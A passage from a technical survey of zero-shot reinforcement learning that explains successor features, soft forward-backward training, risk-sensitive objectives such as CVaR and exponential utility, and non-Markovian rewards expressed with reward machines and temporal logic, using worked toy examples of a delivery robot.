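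The same idea applies to an agent with features. Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, treat imitation as matching the demonstrator's successor features, ψ_E. The successor features of all possible policies form a convex set, and each corner belongs to a policy that is optimal for some task vector. ψ_E may lie inside this set, where maximizing along a direction cannot single it out. If the objective is to minimize the squared distance to ψ_E, the task vector for the next round is ψ_E − ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the average of the agent's successor features so far.

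For example, suppose the delivery robot has only policies A and B, with successor features of (6, 4) and (5, 0), and the porter's are (5.5, 2). After one run of A, the next task vector is (−0.5, −2). B scores −2.5 on this vector and A scores −11, so the robot runs B next. The average of the two runs' successor features then equals the porter's. Brantley and colleagues compute the whole set of achievable successor features exactly, but they could do this only for small, known environments.

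Standard pretrained agents already imitate well in many cases. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used several methods, including feature matching, to turn a few demonstrations into a policy within seconds. The policies matched and often surpassed those of leading methods for learning from recorded data. A single vector can work when the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal for some reward, but it is less suitable for imitating a porter who deliberately varies the route.

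### Making the length of the vector matter

Standard forward-backward training requires only that each policy take a best action according to its own values. In the two-action world, a family of policies that always take the higher-reward action meets this requirement, but each has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, by Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, uses this example to motivate pretraining that also produces random policies.

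The main change is that each policy maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of its action probabilities in the states it visits. If one action is slightly better than another, such a policy chooses it slightly more often, whereas an ordinary optimal policy can choose it every time.

With this bonus, a task vector's length matters as well as its direction, because a larger reward outweighs more of the bonus. Bagatella and colleagues rescale the vectors so that their length ℓ is between 0 and 1, and give the bonus a weight of 1 − ℓ. The policy then chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

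exp( Q(s, a) / (1 − ℓ) )

where Q includes future rewards and future bonuses. At length 0 there is no reward, so the agent chooses uniformly at random. As the length approaches 1, the bonus disappears and the policy becomes deterministic. Standard training draws its practice vectors from the surface of a sphere, and soft training draws them from the whole ball. A separate network learns to predict future bonuses.

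In the two-action world with one feature per action, a vector in the direction (−1, 1) favours going right. Its length determines how often the agent goes left:

| Length of vector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of going left | 50% | 38% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 0% |

The vector of length 0.375 therefore reproduces the demonstrator.

Finding such a vector requires a search, because least squares needs a rating for each state and an objective such as entropy doesn't rate states individually. The program draws many vectors at random and, without acting in the environment, predicts which states and actions each vector's policy would visit. It computes f from each prediction and keeps the vector with the highest score.

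Bagatella and colleagues tried two ways of making the predictions. One reweights the recorded states using the products of the forward and backward features. The other trains an additional network, a flow model, to generate samples of the states each policy would visit.

### What the theorem guarantees

Bagatella and colleagues proved that for any differentiable f and any margin ε above 0, some task vector gives a policy whose score is within ε of the best that any memoryless policy can achieve. The proof has four steps:

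1. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and set the reward to log π(a|s). For any rival policy, the reward plus the randomness bonus in each state then equals, on average, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from π. The total is 0 for π itself and never positive, so π is optimal, and soft training must have learned it.
2. The best policy for f may give some actions no probability. In that case, mix it with a small share α of uniformly random choice, which gives every action a positive probability.
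3. This changes the occupancy measure by at most 2α/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.001, for example, the limit is 0.1.
4. A differentiable f is continuous, and occupancy measures form a closed and bounded set, so a small enough change in the occupancy measure changes the score by less than ε.

The proof assumes that training is exact for every vector. Zheng and colleagues' result implies that exact training would require infinitely many dimensions in continuous environments like those in the experiments, where the agents used 50 dimensions. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable vector exists, and a random search may miss it.

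The proof uses only continuity, so it covers the robustness formula even where two rewards tie for the lowest and the formula isn't differentiable. The best policy often lies at such a tie. The proof doesn't directly cover a hard limit, where the score can drop suddenly.

### Experiments on a plane

In the first experiment, the agent starts at the origin of a plane, jumps to a point of its choice and stays there, so a deterministic policy always ends up at a single point. For each task, Bagatella and colleagues sampled 1,024 vectors, chose the one with the best predicted score and tested its policy. They repeated this with three separately trained agents per method. In the table, 0 is roughly the worst score and 1 roughly the best, and both methods use the flow model. The disc is centred on (0, 0.5) and has a radius of about 0.45.

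| Task | Standard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the disc | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy a demonstrator who always goes to one point | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Copy a demonstrator who goes to all points on a line equally often | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exploration: spread visits as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Constrained: spend as much time as possible in the disc, but less than 90 per cent | 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.52 |
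| Robust: maximise the smaller of the time inside and the time outside the disc | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The soft method clearly does better on exploration. Its result on the constrained task is much less certain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to beyond the maximum possible value of 1. Two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would give about the same average and interval.

The standard method scores 0.79 on the robust task, which is surprisingly high for policies that are almost deterministic. This is possibly because a policy can aim at the edge of the disc, so that its small remaining scatter falls on both sides of it.

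Most of the soft method's success depended on the flow model. Without it, the scores were 0.49 for exploration, 0.00 for the constrained task and 0.39 for the robust one. On exploration, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.01 without the flow model and 1.00 with it. Without the flow model, the search did little better than choosing a vector at random, even though the agent had learned suitable policies.

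### Experiments with simulated bodies

Bagatella and colleagues then trained five agents per method in each of four environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks. Both methods again use the flow model. The next table gives the scores for variety and for imitating a demonstrator with random noise in its actions, counting both states and actions. Higher scores are better.

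| Environment | Variety: standard | Variety: soft | Imitation: standard | Imitation: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 9.86 | 18.01 | −9.40 | −1.48 |
| Cheetah | 11.68 | 17.83 | −7.25 | −1.02 |
| Quadruped | 10.11 | 19.10 | −9.92 | −0.76 |
| Maze | 10.52 | 15.54 | −6.45 | −1.39 |

No deterministic policy can be best for these two objectives, and the soft method scored much higher on both. But it also scored much higher at copying a deterministic demonstrator, with −1.53 against −9.43 on the walker, for example. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that a random policy close to the demonstrator's is easier to find than the exact deterministic one. The scoring formula may also contribute, because it heavily penalises time spent on actions the demonstrator hardly ever takes. A slightly wrong deterministic policy spends all its time on such actions, whereas a random one spends some of its time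 on the right ones.

The differences were smaller when the score counted only the states visited. The soft method still achieved more variety on the walker, cheetah and quadruped, but the two methods tied in the maze. They also tied at copying the walker's states.

The methods' scores on the robust and constrained tasks were within the margin of error in all four environments. The robust score was the smaller of the agent's average speeds in two directions. The constrained task rewarded velocity in one direction, provided the agent sometimes moved the other way. An agent could probably do both tasks without randomness by moving one way and then the other. Some of the ties may also have occurred because neither method did well. On the quadruped's robust task, the soft method scored 0.08, and a randomly chosen policy from the standard agent scored 0.07.

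The wider range of policies barely reduced performance on ordinary reward tasks. With vectors at or near full length, the soft method matched the standard one overall and did better on the quadruped.

### An address for a policy

Soft training doesn't turn variety or imitation into directions. The vector of length 0.375 in the two-action world represents a moderate preference for going right, combined with a bonus for randomness. It doesn't encode a demonstrator or a target of 30 per cent. It selects a policy that serves the objective, but the user has to supply f separately and use it to search for the vector.

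A vector that produces the desired behaviour can stop working when the environment changes. If someone adds a third door with the same reward as the left one, the robot goes left only 23 per cent of the time with the same vector. The user would have to search for a new vector, using a model that can predict behaviour in the new building. Adding vectors is also unreliable. The vector for exploring plus the vector for walking generally isn't the vector for a varied walk, because the score for exploring isn't a sum of rewards. If soft training is exact, small changes to a vector cause small changes in behaviour, whereas a standard agent can switch abruptly from one action to another.

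Sometimes a person wants several good policies that behave differently. For instance, a robot with a damaged leg needs a gait that doesn't use that leg. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, search a pretrained agent's task vectors for such a collection. They divide possible behaviours into a grid of 2,500 cells, according to measurements such as which feet touch the ground, and keep the best vector found for each cell. They generate new candidates by randomly changing stored vectors or by moving a stored vector 2 per cent of the way towards the least-squares vector for the task.

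This method did better than searching over policy network weights, which scored close to zero on the hardest tasks. But it tests every candidate by running it in the environment, using 200,000 episodes per search, so it needs a simulator. A single address can't specify this kind of variety, because the objective concerns a whole set of policies.

### What occupancy measures leave out

Some objectives cannot be expressed even if f can be any function. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows that no numerical score can represent certain strict priorities. Suppose safety always takes priority over earnings, and both can vary continuously. Each level of safety would need its own separate interval of scores to leave room for different earnings. Only countably many separate intervals fit on the number line, which is too few for the uncountably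 many levels of safety.

A more common difficulty, which also affects limits on average harm, is that people often care about each run. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the score of the average run, f(E[d]), from the average score of the runs, E[f(d)]. The two are equal for a weighted sum. For entropy, the score of the average run can be higher, because runs that are monotonous in different ways can have a varied average. Imitation and some measures of risk have the same problem.

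For example, a robot that goes left with probability 0.3 on each trip matches the porter's average exactly. But it goes left exactly three times in only 27 per cent of ten-trip runs. A robot that counts its trips can do so in every run.

Mutti and colleagues compared policies of these two kinds in tiny environments, using 1,000 runs for each. In the exploration task, a policy with memory visited all three states equally often in every six-step run, while the best policy for the average occupancy measure sometimes failed to. The results were similar for imitation over 12 steps and for a risk-averse investment task. They also proved that when the score depends on n runs together, the loss from optimising the wrong quantity shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so the choice between the two kinds of policy matters little when a thousand robots are judged by their combined behaviour, though it can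 matter a lot for a single robot.

Better search over task vectors wouldn't solve this problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* also proves that two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure produce the same distribution over runs. Some function f therefore ranks memoryless policies correctly even for an objective about individual runs, although f may be hard to compute. But the best policy for such an objective may depend on earlier events in the run, and a soft forward-backward agent can represent such a policy only if its state includes that history.

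## Attitudes to risk

People often care about both the average result and how much results vary from run to run. Suppose the delivery robot has one job in the morning and one in the afternoon, without discounting. Its manager can choose between two plans. Under plan A, one coin flip decides both payments, so the robot earns either 10 for each job or nothing all day. Under plan B, the coin flip decides which job pays 10, and the other pays nothing.

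| Plan | Coin | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A | tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | heads | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | tails | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A cautious manager prefers plan B, which always earns 10. But each job pays 10 with probability ½ under either plan, so any Markov reward over the payments has the same expected sum for both plans, even if it values morning and afternoon payments differently. By the equal-occupancy test, no such reward ranks plan B above plan A.

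Rewarding the square root of each payment doesn't distinguish the two plans. Each job then has an expected reward of ½√10 ≈ 1.58, which adds up to 3.16 under both plans. The square root has to apply to the day's total. Plan A is then worth ½√0 + ½√20 ≈ 2.24, and plan B is worth √10 ≈ 3.16.

### Three definitions of risk aversion

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility, such as the square root. Another definition subtracts a penalty for the variance of the total from the mean total. A third uses the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level τ, which is the average total over the worst share τ of outcomes. At τ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of τ represent more caution.

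| Definition | Score | Plan A | Plan B | Obeys the four classical axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave utility | expected √total | 2.24 | 3.16 | Yes |
| Variance penalty | mean − 0.05 × variance | 5 | 10 | No |
| CVaR | average of the worst half | 0 | 10 | No |

Like the variance penalty, CVaR violates independence. A gamble that pays 0 with probability ¼ and 20 otherwise has a CVaR of 10, because the worst half of its outcomes consists equally of 0s and 20s. A guaranteed 10 has the same CVaR. A coin-flip between the two options pays 0 with probability ⅛, 10 with probability ½ and 20 with probability ⅜. Its worst half averages 7.5, so the coin-flip ranks below both options, although independence requires a tie.

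These two definitions have a common structure. For a total G and a penalty weight λ,

mean − λ × variance = the largest value, over all b, of E[ G − λ(G − b)² ]

CVaR = the largest value, over all b, of E[ b + min(G − b, 0)/τ ]

For any fixed reference point b, each expression is an ordinary expected utility. But the best b depends on the option, so the person in effect uses a different utility function for each option. A coin-flip between two options must be scored with a single b, so its score is never above the average of their separate scores. Variance penalties and CVaR therefore give no reason to randomise between policies, unlike limits on average harm or the wish for variety.

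The variance penalty is hard to defend as a human goal. With a weight of 0.05, it ranks a certain 0 above a coin flip between 0 and 60, although nobody could lose by accepting the coin flip. CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, never does this, because raising some outcomes can't lower that average.

### Why another reward doesn't help

A designer might hope to make an agent cautious by replacing its reward with a better chosen one. The theorem by Skalse and Abate mentioned earlier rules this out in general. Suppose that two rewards rank all trajectories in the same order by their discounted totals, G₁ and G₂. Then

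G₁ = b G₂ + a

for some number a and some positive number b. The new reward can therefore only rescale and shift the old totals, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged. A square root, a logarithm or any other curved, increasing function of the totals would keep the order of the trajectories without having this form, so no Markov reward produces it.

The theorem assumes that both rewards use the same discount factor, that this factor is at least 0.5, and that the two orders agree on every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment.

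Trajectories that contain only two state-action pairs, X and Y, show where 0.5 comes from. With γ = 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Depending on which steps go to X, it can get any amount of discounted time between 0 and 2, just as binary digits can express any number in that range. With γ = 0.4, X gets at least 1 if it has the first step and at most 0.67 if it doesn't, so the amounts in between are impossible. When all amounts are possible, the ties between trajectories determine the reward up to scale and shift. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem fails below 0.5, but they note that designers typically use 0.9 or more.

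The theorem does not rule out a reward that makes one particular cautious policy optimal. *Value Flows* (2025) describes a test of such caution, in which an agent moves along a chain of states and can choose "replace" or "not replace". The policy with the highest average total reward never replaces, while the policy with the highest average over the worst tenth of outcomes replaces near the end, where the reward varies widely. Standard Q-learning, which maximises expected reward, found only the policy that never replaces. An engineer could obtain the cautious policy by adding a penalty for not replacing there, but like other tuned penalties, it could fail in an environment with different odds.

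### Adding a running total

If the state includes the day's earnings so far, the manager can reward each payment by how much it raises the square root of the total. Under plan A, the morning is worth ½√10 ≈ 1.58 on average. The afternoon payment raises the total from 10 to 20 when it comes, so the afternoon is worth ½(√20 − √10) ≈ 0.65 on average. The sum is ½√20 ≈ 2.24. Under plan B, the afternoon payment comes only when the total is still 0, so the morning and afternoon are each worth 1.58 on average, and the sum is √10 ≈ 3.16.

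Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea into a general method. They call the running total "stock" and update it after each reward r by

new stock = (old stock + r) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards on the same scale as time passes. In a finite task without discounting, the method can optimise any expected utility of the total reward. Without the stock, dynamic programming can do this only for linear and exponential utilities. For endless discounted tasks, the guarantees cover fewer utilities but still cover the one needed for CVaR.

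CVaR also requires a reference point, which is set by the stock's starting value. The program solves the task for many starting values and picks the best. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) extends this approach to a wider class of risk measures. It proves that, for some starting value, an agent that maximises expected reward in the enlarged world is also optimal for the risk measure.

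The starting stock can serve as an instruction. An agent that aims for a final stock of 0 and earns 1 per apple will collect three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and got it to finish with various requested scores by changing only the starting stock.

Their agent is trained on a known reward, so it can keep a running total of that reward. An agent pretrained before anyone has chosen a task would have to track a running total for each feature instead, because the eventual reward will be φ·z and its total will be the dot product of z with the feature totals. For a task vector of BFM-Zero's size, this would add 256 numbers to the state, and the next section discusses the drawbacks of enlarging the state this way. The features would also have to represent curved functions of those totals, such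 as the increases in the square root. A user could then still state the task as a vector, but only if the agent's developers had planned for attitudes to risk before pretraining.

### Successor features with a measure of spread

Exponential utility doesn't require a running total, because past earnings don't affect how it ranks future gambles. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, use it to make successor features sensitive to risk. They score a random total G by

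U = (1/β) log E[ e^(βG) ]

which is the certain amount that a person with exponential utility finds exactly as good as the gamble. Negative values of β express caution. When β is close to 0,

U ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance

With β = −0.1, plan A has an exact score of 5.66 and an approximate score of 5, while plan B scores 10 on both. With β = −1, plan A's exact score is 0.69, but the approximation gives −40, even though plan A's total can never be below 0. The approximation is therefore safe only when β is close to zero, and it must be closer when the totals vary more.

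The advantage of the approximation is that it works with features. If the reward is φ·w, then

U ≈ ψ·w + (β/2) w·Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals. It records how much each total varies and how far each pair of totals rises and falls together. The agent learns ψ and Σ once for each stored policy, and the user supplies the weights w and the caution β later. This keeps most of the single-vector interface. But doubling w doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so the vector's length now matters as well as its direction. With 256 features, Σ also has 32,896 different entries to learn.

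In the two-payment example, the features are the morning and afternoon payments, with weights (1, 1). Both plans have ψ = (5, 5), and each payment has a variance of 25. The covariance is 25 under plan A, where the payments come together, and −25 under plan B, where one replaces the other. The variance of the total is 25 + 25 + 50 = 100 for plan A and 25 + 25 − 50 = 0 for plan B. The score therefore distinguishes the two plans, which ordinary successor features cannot do.

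Gimelfarb and colleagues also extended generalised policy improvement, the rule for combining stored policies, to exponential utility, and proved a similar guarantee. For this to work, the scores used to compare policies must account for risk. In a grid with two kinds of trap, they stored one policy that avoided both and another that ignored both, then penalised only one kind. Scoring the stored policies by exponential utility produced the best cautious route, but scoring them by expected reward did not, although both policies were optimal for their original tasks.

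Their larger experiments used two simulated environments:

- In a building with four rooms, the agent collected objects over 128 tasks and could trigger traps on the way. It learned ψ and Σ exactly, in tables. With β = −2, it earned less than an agent with ordinary successor features, because it left the objects near the traps, but it triggered fewer traps as the tasks went on. The ordinary agent triggered slightly more.
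- A robot arm trained on four targets and then had to reach eight others, some of them in areas that randomly gave penalties. The cautious agent incurred considerably fewer penalties than the ordinary one. It often hovered just outside a risky area, as near to the target as it could safely get.

For the robot arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues found the full covariance matrix too hard to learn with neural networks, so they modelled each feature separately. This was enough to detect places with highly variable rewards. But without covariances, plans A and B both appear to have a variance of 25 + 25 = 50, so the method can no longer distinguish them. They list this independence assumption as a limitation and add that CVaR would be difficult to include because it depends on percentiles.

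### The whole distribution

An occupancy measure averages the time spent in each state over all runs. In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) define the distributional successor measure, which gives the probability of each way the agent might divide its discounted time between states in a single run. For plan A, it would contain two kinds of run, one in which both jobs pay and one in which neither does. For plan B, every run would contain one paid job. The two plans have the same occupancy measure but different distributional successor measures.

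Once someone supplies a reward, they can multiply it into each kind of run to get the full distribution of total reward. From that distribution, they can calculate a CVaR, a variance or an expected utility without more training. The reward can lie outside the span of a fixed set of features, but it must be a definite number for each state, because random rewards may depend on the path the agent took, and the measure doesn't record that dependence.

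Wiltzer and colleagues approximated the distribution with a set of generative models, each of which produces sample states from one kind of run. They tested this method on a pendulum and on a point moving through a windy square. It predicted the distributions much more accurately than a model that simulates runs step by step, because that model's errors accumulated. They also compared two policies on two new rewards. On one reward, one policy had the better mean and the other had the better average over the worst 40 per cent of outcomes. The method ranked the policies correctly by both standards, which no method based only on the ordinary occupancy measure could do.

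*Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, for rewards inside the feature span, knowing the joint distribution of the feature totals is enough. Learning such a distribution in many dimensions is difficult, and researchers are still working on it. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) compares distributions through one-dimensional projections, and *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents them with a set of sample points.

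A test problem in the latter paper shows why rare outcomes need accurate modelling. For one of its two kinds of reward, a safe action yields a total of about 50, while a risky one usually yields 60 and occasionally −80. If the bad result occurs 5 per cent of the time, the risky action is better on average, by 53 to 50. But its worst 5 per cent of outcomes average −80, against about 49 for the safe action. With a model that missed the −80 result, the risky action would look better even for the most cautious user.

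### Judging a policy and finding one

The distributional successor measure describes a single policy. The manager can use it to see which of two policies is less risky, but it doesn't produce a third that is better than both. Testing every policy is impractical, since even a world with 20 states and two actions has more than a million deterministic policies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary long-run predictions, where finding the best policy may require a search that takes a lot of computation.

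Standard pretrained agents avoid the search by taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which works because they maximise expected reward. For CVaR or a square-root utility, the best action may depend on how much reward the robot has already collected, so this method fails unless the state includes that total.

One can restore the shortcut by changing the objective. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) applies CVaR at every step instead of once to the total:

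Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × CVaR of the value of the next state

An agent can maximise the average of the worst half of outcomes at each step, but this is more pessimistic than maximising the average of the worst half of totals. Suppose that two jobs each pay 0 or 10, depending on separate coin flips. The worst half of the totals averages 5. Taking the worst half at each step gives 0, because it counts only the worse result of each flip. The stepwise objective is equivalent to maximising expected reward in a world where bad transitions are more likely than they really are.

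*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also deals with altered transitions, but for a different purpose. The user supplies one vector for the reward and another for the environment's behaviour, such as how slippery the floor is. In a grid world with unfamiliar combinations of the two, the agent chose the right action 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for universal successor features. The agent still maximises expected reward, so it rates plans A and B equally.

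Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrieve a policy from a task vector in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*. Their system learns which feature totals can follow from each state in the recorded data, and which action leads towards each total. Given a task vector, it searches for the reachable totals with the highest reward and takes the action that leads towards them. In one medium-sized maze it scored 631, against 394 for universal successor features and 294 for a forward-backward agent. A method that plans with a learned model did much better than their system at making a one-legged robot hop forwards.

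Despite its name, this system cannot express caution. Its theory assumes a deterministic environment, where different outcomes come only from different choices. If an outcome depends on a coin flip, the system can treat a lucky result as one it can choose. Given plans A and B, it would pick A because A can yield the 20. Zhu and colleagues found that it still performed well on data with noisy actions, but they expect it to work best without randomness.

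Another approach gives the agent a separate input for risk. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation agent that trains with many weightings of bad, middling and good outcomes. CVaR is one such weighting, with equal weight on the worst outcomes and none on the rest. After training, the agent scores each action by the least favourable weighting in a plausible set, which suits a user who isn't sure how cautious to be.

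### Learning from cautious people

Engineers sometimes infer a reward from a person's behaviour. Suppose a porter chooses a job that pays 4 for certain over a coin flip between 0 and 10. If the engineers assume he maximises expected reward, they must conclude that a payment of 10 is worth less to him than two payments of 4. A robot with the inferred reward would choose two certain payments of 4 over a certain payment of 10, which the porter would never do.

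*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this kind of failure in simulated robots. Each method learned from ten recorded runs by agents trained to maximise CVaR. An established imitation method that assumes indifference to risk did poorly, as did a version of the paper's own method that matched only the average total reward. Matching the whole distribution of total rewards worked better.

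*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) also aims to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of total reward, using policies that take the running total as an input. When the demonstrator's reward function is unknown but belongs to a list of candidates, the method keeps a separate running total for each candidate.

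## Objectives that depend on what happened earlier

The running total that a cautious robot needs is a simple kind of memory. Many everyday objectives need memory for reasons that have nothing to do with risk:

- Keeping a promise: returning a book by Friday matters more if the borrower promised to do so.
- Doing something exactly once: the first payment of a bill is right and the second is a mistake.
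- Finishing steps in order: a nurse must wash her hands before she touches a wound.
- Not repeating an offence: a second offence is worse than a first, even if the act is the same.

For these objectives, the value of an act depends on earlier events that the current state may not show. They are called non-Markovian because a reward based only on the current state and action can't express them. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that such objectives may be more common in practice than Markovian ones.

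### Tea or coffee

Suppose a visitor meets the delivery robot at the door, asks for tea or coffee with equal probability, and leaves. At the next step the robot is in the kitchen, which looks the same whatever the visitor asked for, and makes one of the two drinks. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen step counts for 0.9 units of discounted time. The table shows how three robots divide those 0.9 units. One always makes the right drink, one always makes the wrong drink, and one flips a coin.

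| What happens in the kitchen | Right drink | Wrong drink | Coin-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, after an order for tea | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Tea, after an order for coffee | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Coffee, after an order for coffee | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Coffee, after an order for tea | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| **All tea** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **All coffee** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The order isn't part of the kitchen state, so the occupancy measure contains only the two totals at the bottom. These are the same for all three robots. By the equal-occupancy test, no Markov reward ranks the right drink above the wrong one. A general utility can't either, because it is a function of the occupancy measure and so gives all three robots the same score.

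The robot's policy has a similar problem. If it sees only the current state, it makes tea with some fixed probability p, so the chance that it makes the right drink is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. A robot that remembers one bit, tea or coffee, can be right every time.

The reward and the policy both need that bit. If only the reward depends on the order, the robot gets more reward for the right drink but can't tell which drink that is, so it still makes the right one only 50 per cent of the time. If only the policy can use the order, the robot can follow it but has no incentive to. A reward for making tea, for example, would lead it to make tea for everyone.

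The objective of doing something exactly once fails in the same way. A robot that gives a patient one dose, at either the morning or the evening round, can have the same occupancy measure as one that gives either two doses or none. The doses follow the same pattern as the payments in plans A and B.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small device for adding the missing memory. It has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, describe how it works at each step:

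1. A labelling function lists which of a fixed set of yes-or-no conditions hold in the environment, such as "tea ordered" or "coffee served".
2. The machine moves to a new internal state, which depends on its present internal state and on the list.
3. It gives a reward, which depends on the same two things.

This continues until the machine reaches an internal state that ends the task. For the visitor's order, four internal states are enough:

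| Internal state | Condition | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order yet | tea ordered | Tea owed | 0 |
| No order yet | coffee ordered | Coffee owed | 0 |
| Tea owed | tea served | Finished | 1 |
| Tea owed | coffee served | Finished | 0 |
| Coffee owed | coffee served | Finished | 1 |
| Coffee owed | tea served | Finished | 0 |

We can treat the environment's state and the machine's internal state as one larger state. "Kitchen, tea owed" and "kitchen, coffee owed" are then different states, and the first four rows of the earlier table become separate entries in the occupancy measure. A reward of 1 for making the drink owed is now an ordinary Markov reward. It gives the obedient robot a value of 0.9, the disobedient one 0 and the coin-flipper 0.45. The policy must take both parts of the state as input. Li, Klassen and colleagues note that it then needs no other record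 of the past, provided the labels are correct.

The other examples need machines of a similar size. For the bill, one internal state means "unpaid" and another means "paid". A payment earns a reward of 1 in the "unpaid" state and −1 in the "paid" state. A penalty could be 1 for a first offence and 10 for each later one. Steps in a fixed order need one internal state for each step completed. A finite machine can't keep an unlimited count, so it can't check that someone has returned exactly as many favours as they received unless the number of favours has a maximum.

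### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a whole run in a formula instead of a table of transitions. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not": F means "eventually", G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The robot's task is

G(tea ordered → F tea served) and G(coffee ordered → F coffee served)

If the robot could make both drinks, it could satisfy this formula by always making both, so the formula would need another clause to forbid the unwanted drink. The rule against repeating an offence is G(offence → X G not offence).

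A formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that don't, whereas a reward machine can also give partial credit, such as a reward of 0.3 for the wrong drink. A program can convert many formulas into reward machines that give a reward of 1 for the transition that completes the task and 0 for every other transition. The conversion doesn't cover formulas that no finite run can settle, such as "return to the charging point again and again forever".

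Rewards that come only on completion are hard to learn from. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), which uses a related logic, points out that an agent gets no guidance until the whole sequence satisfies the formula, and recommends rewarding partial progress. It also shows how to build the smallest equivalent Markov decision process.

### Is every objective Markov in a rich enough state?

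As with the rule about using the same door, a defender of Markov rewards can blame these failures on a poor description of the state. In principle this is right, because a reward can depend on anything that has happened if the state is the entire history. For the drinks, a notepad would be enough, because the current state would include the order if the robot wrote it down and could see the pad from the kitchen.

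But developers would have to add this memory before pretraining the agent, as with the running totals for risk. Li and colleagues compute BFM-Zero's task features from single states, so no feature can record what happened earlier. If an engineer added the visitor's order to the state later, they could define a reward that depends on it, but the agent would have no feature to represent that reward and no policy that takes the order as an input.

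Ratings of recorded behaviour can't make up for features that don't distinguish tea orders from coffee orders. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of each order, with drinks made at random, and a person gives 1 to each right drink and 0 to each wrong one. The average rating is 0.5 for making tea and 0.5 for making coffee. If the features can tell the two actions apart but not the two orders, least squares returns these averages, and both drinks get the same score. If 60 per cent of visitors had asked for tea, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would make tea for everyone. More ratings would make these averages more precise but wouldn't help the robot match the drink to the order.

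Developers could try to record everything that might matter, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of events. Ten yes-or-no events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or nearly 10 million if the order in which they first happened also matters.

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated office with 120 positions and ten conditions that can be true or false. Tracking whether each condition had changed would give 120 × 1,024 = 122,880 combinations. The researchers tracked only whether the agent had broken a decoration, which gives 240. A reward machine for one known task is also small. "Get coffee, then go to the office" needs three internal states, or 360 combinations. The large number comes from having to prepare for tasks that haven't been specified yet.

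### Zero-shot agents with memory

Some pretrained agents have a memory. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) gave a forward-backward agent a recurrent neural network that summarises its last 32 observations and actions. The features, the long-run predictions and the policy all use such summaries in place of the current state.

The memory was meant to help the agent cope with unreliable sensors. Jeen and colleagues tested three simulated bodies under two conditions, one with noise added to the observations and one with 20 per cent of them blanked out at random. In five of the six cases, an ordinary forward-backward agent scored less than half as much as one that saw the true state. On the four-legged robot, the agent with memory came close to the score of the one that saw the true state. In all six cases, it did about as well as,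 or better than, an agent given its last four observations.

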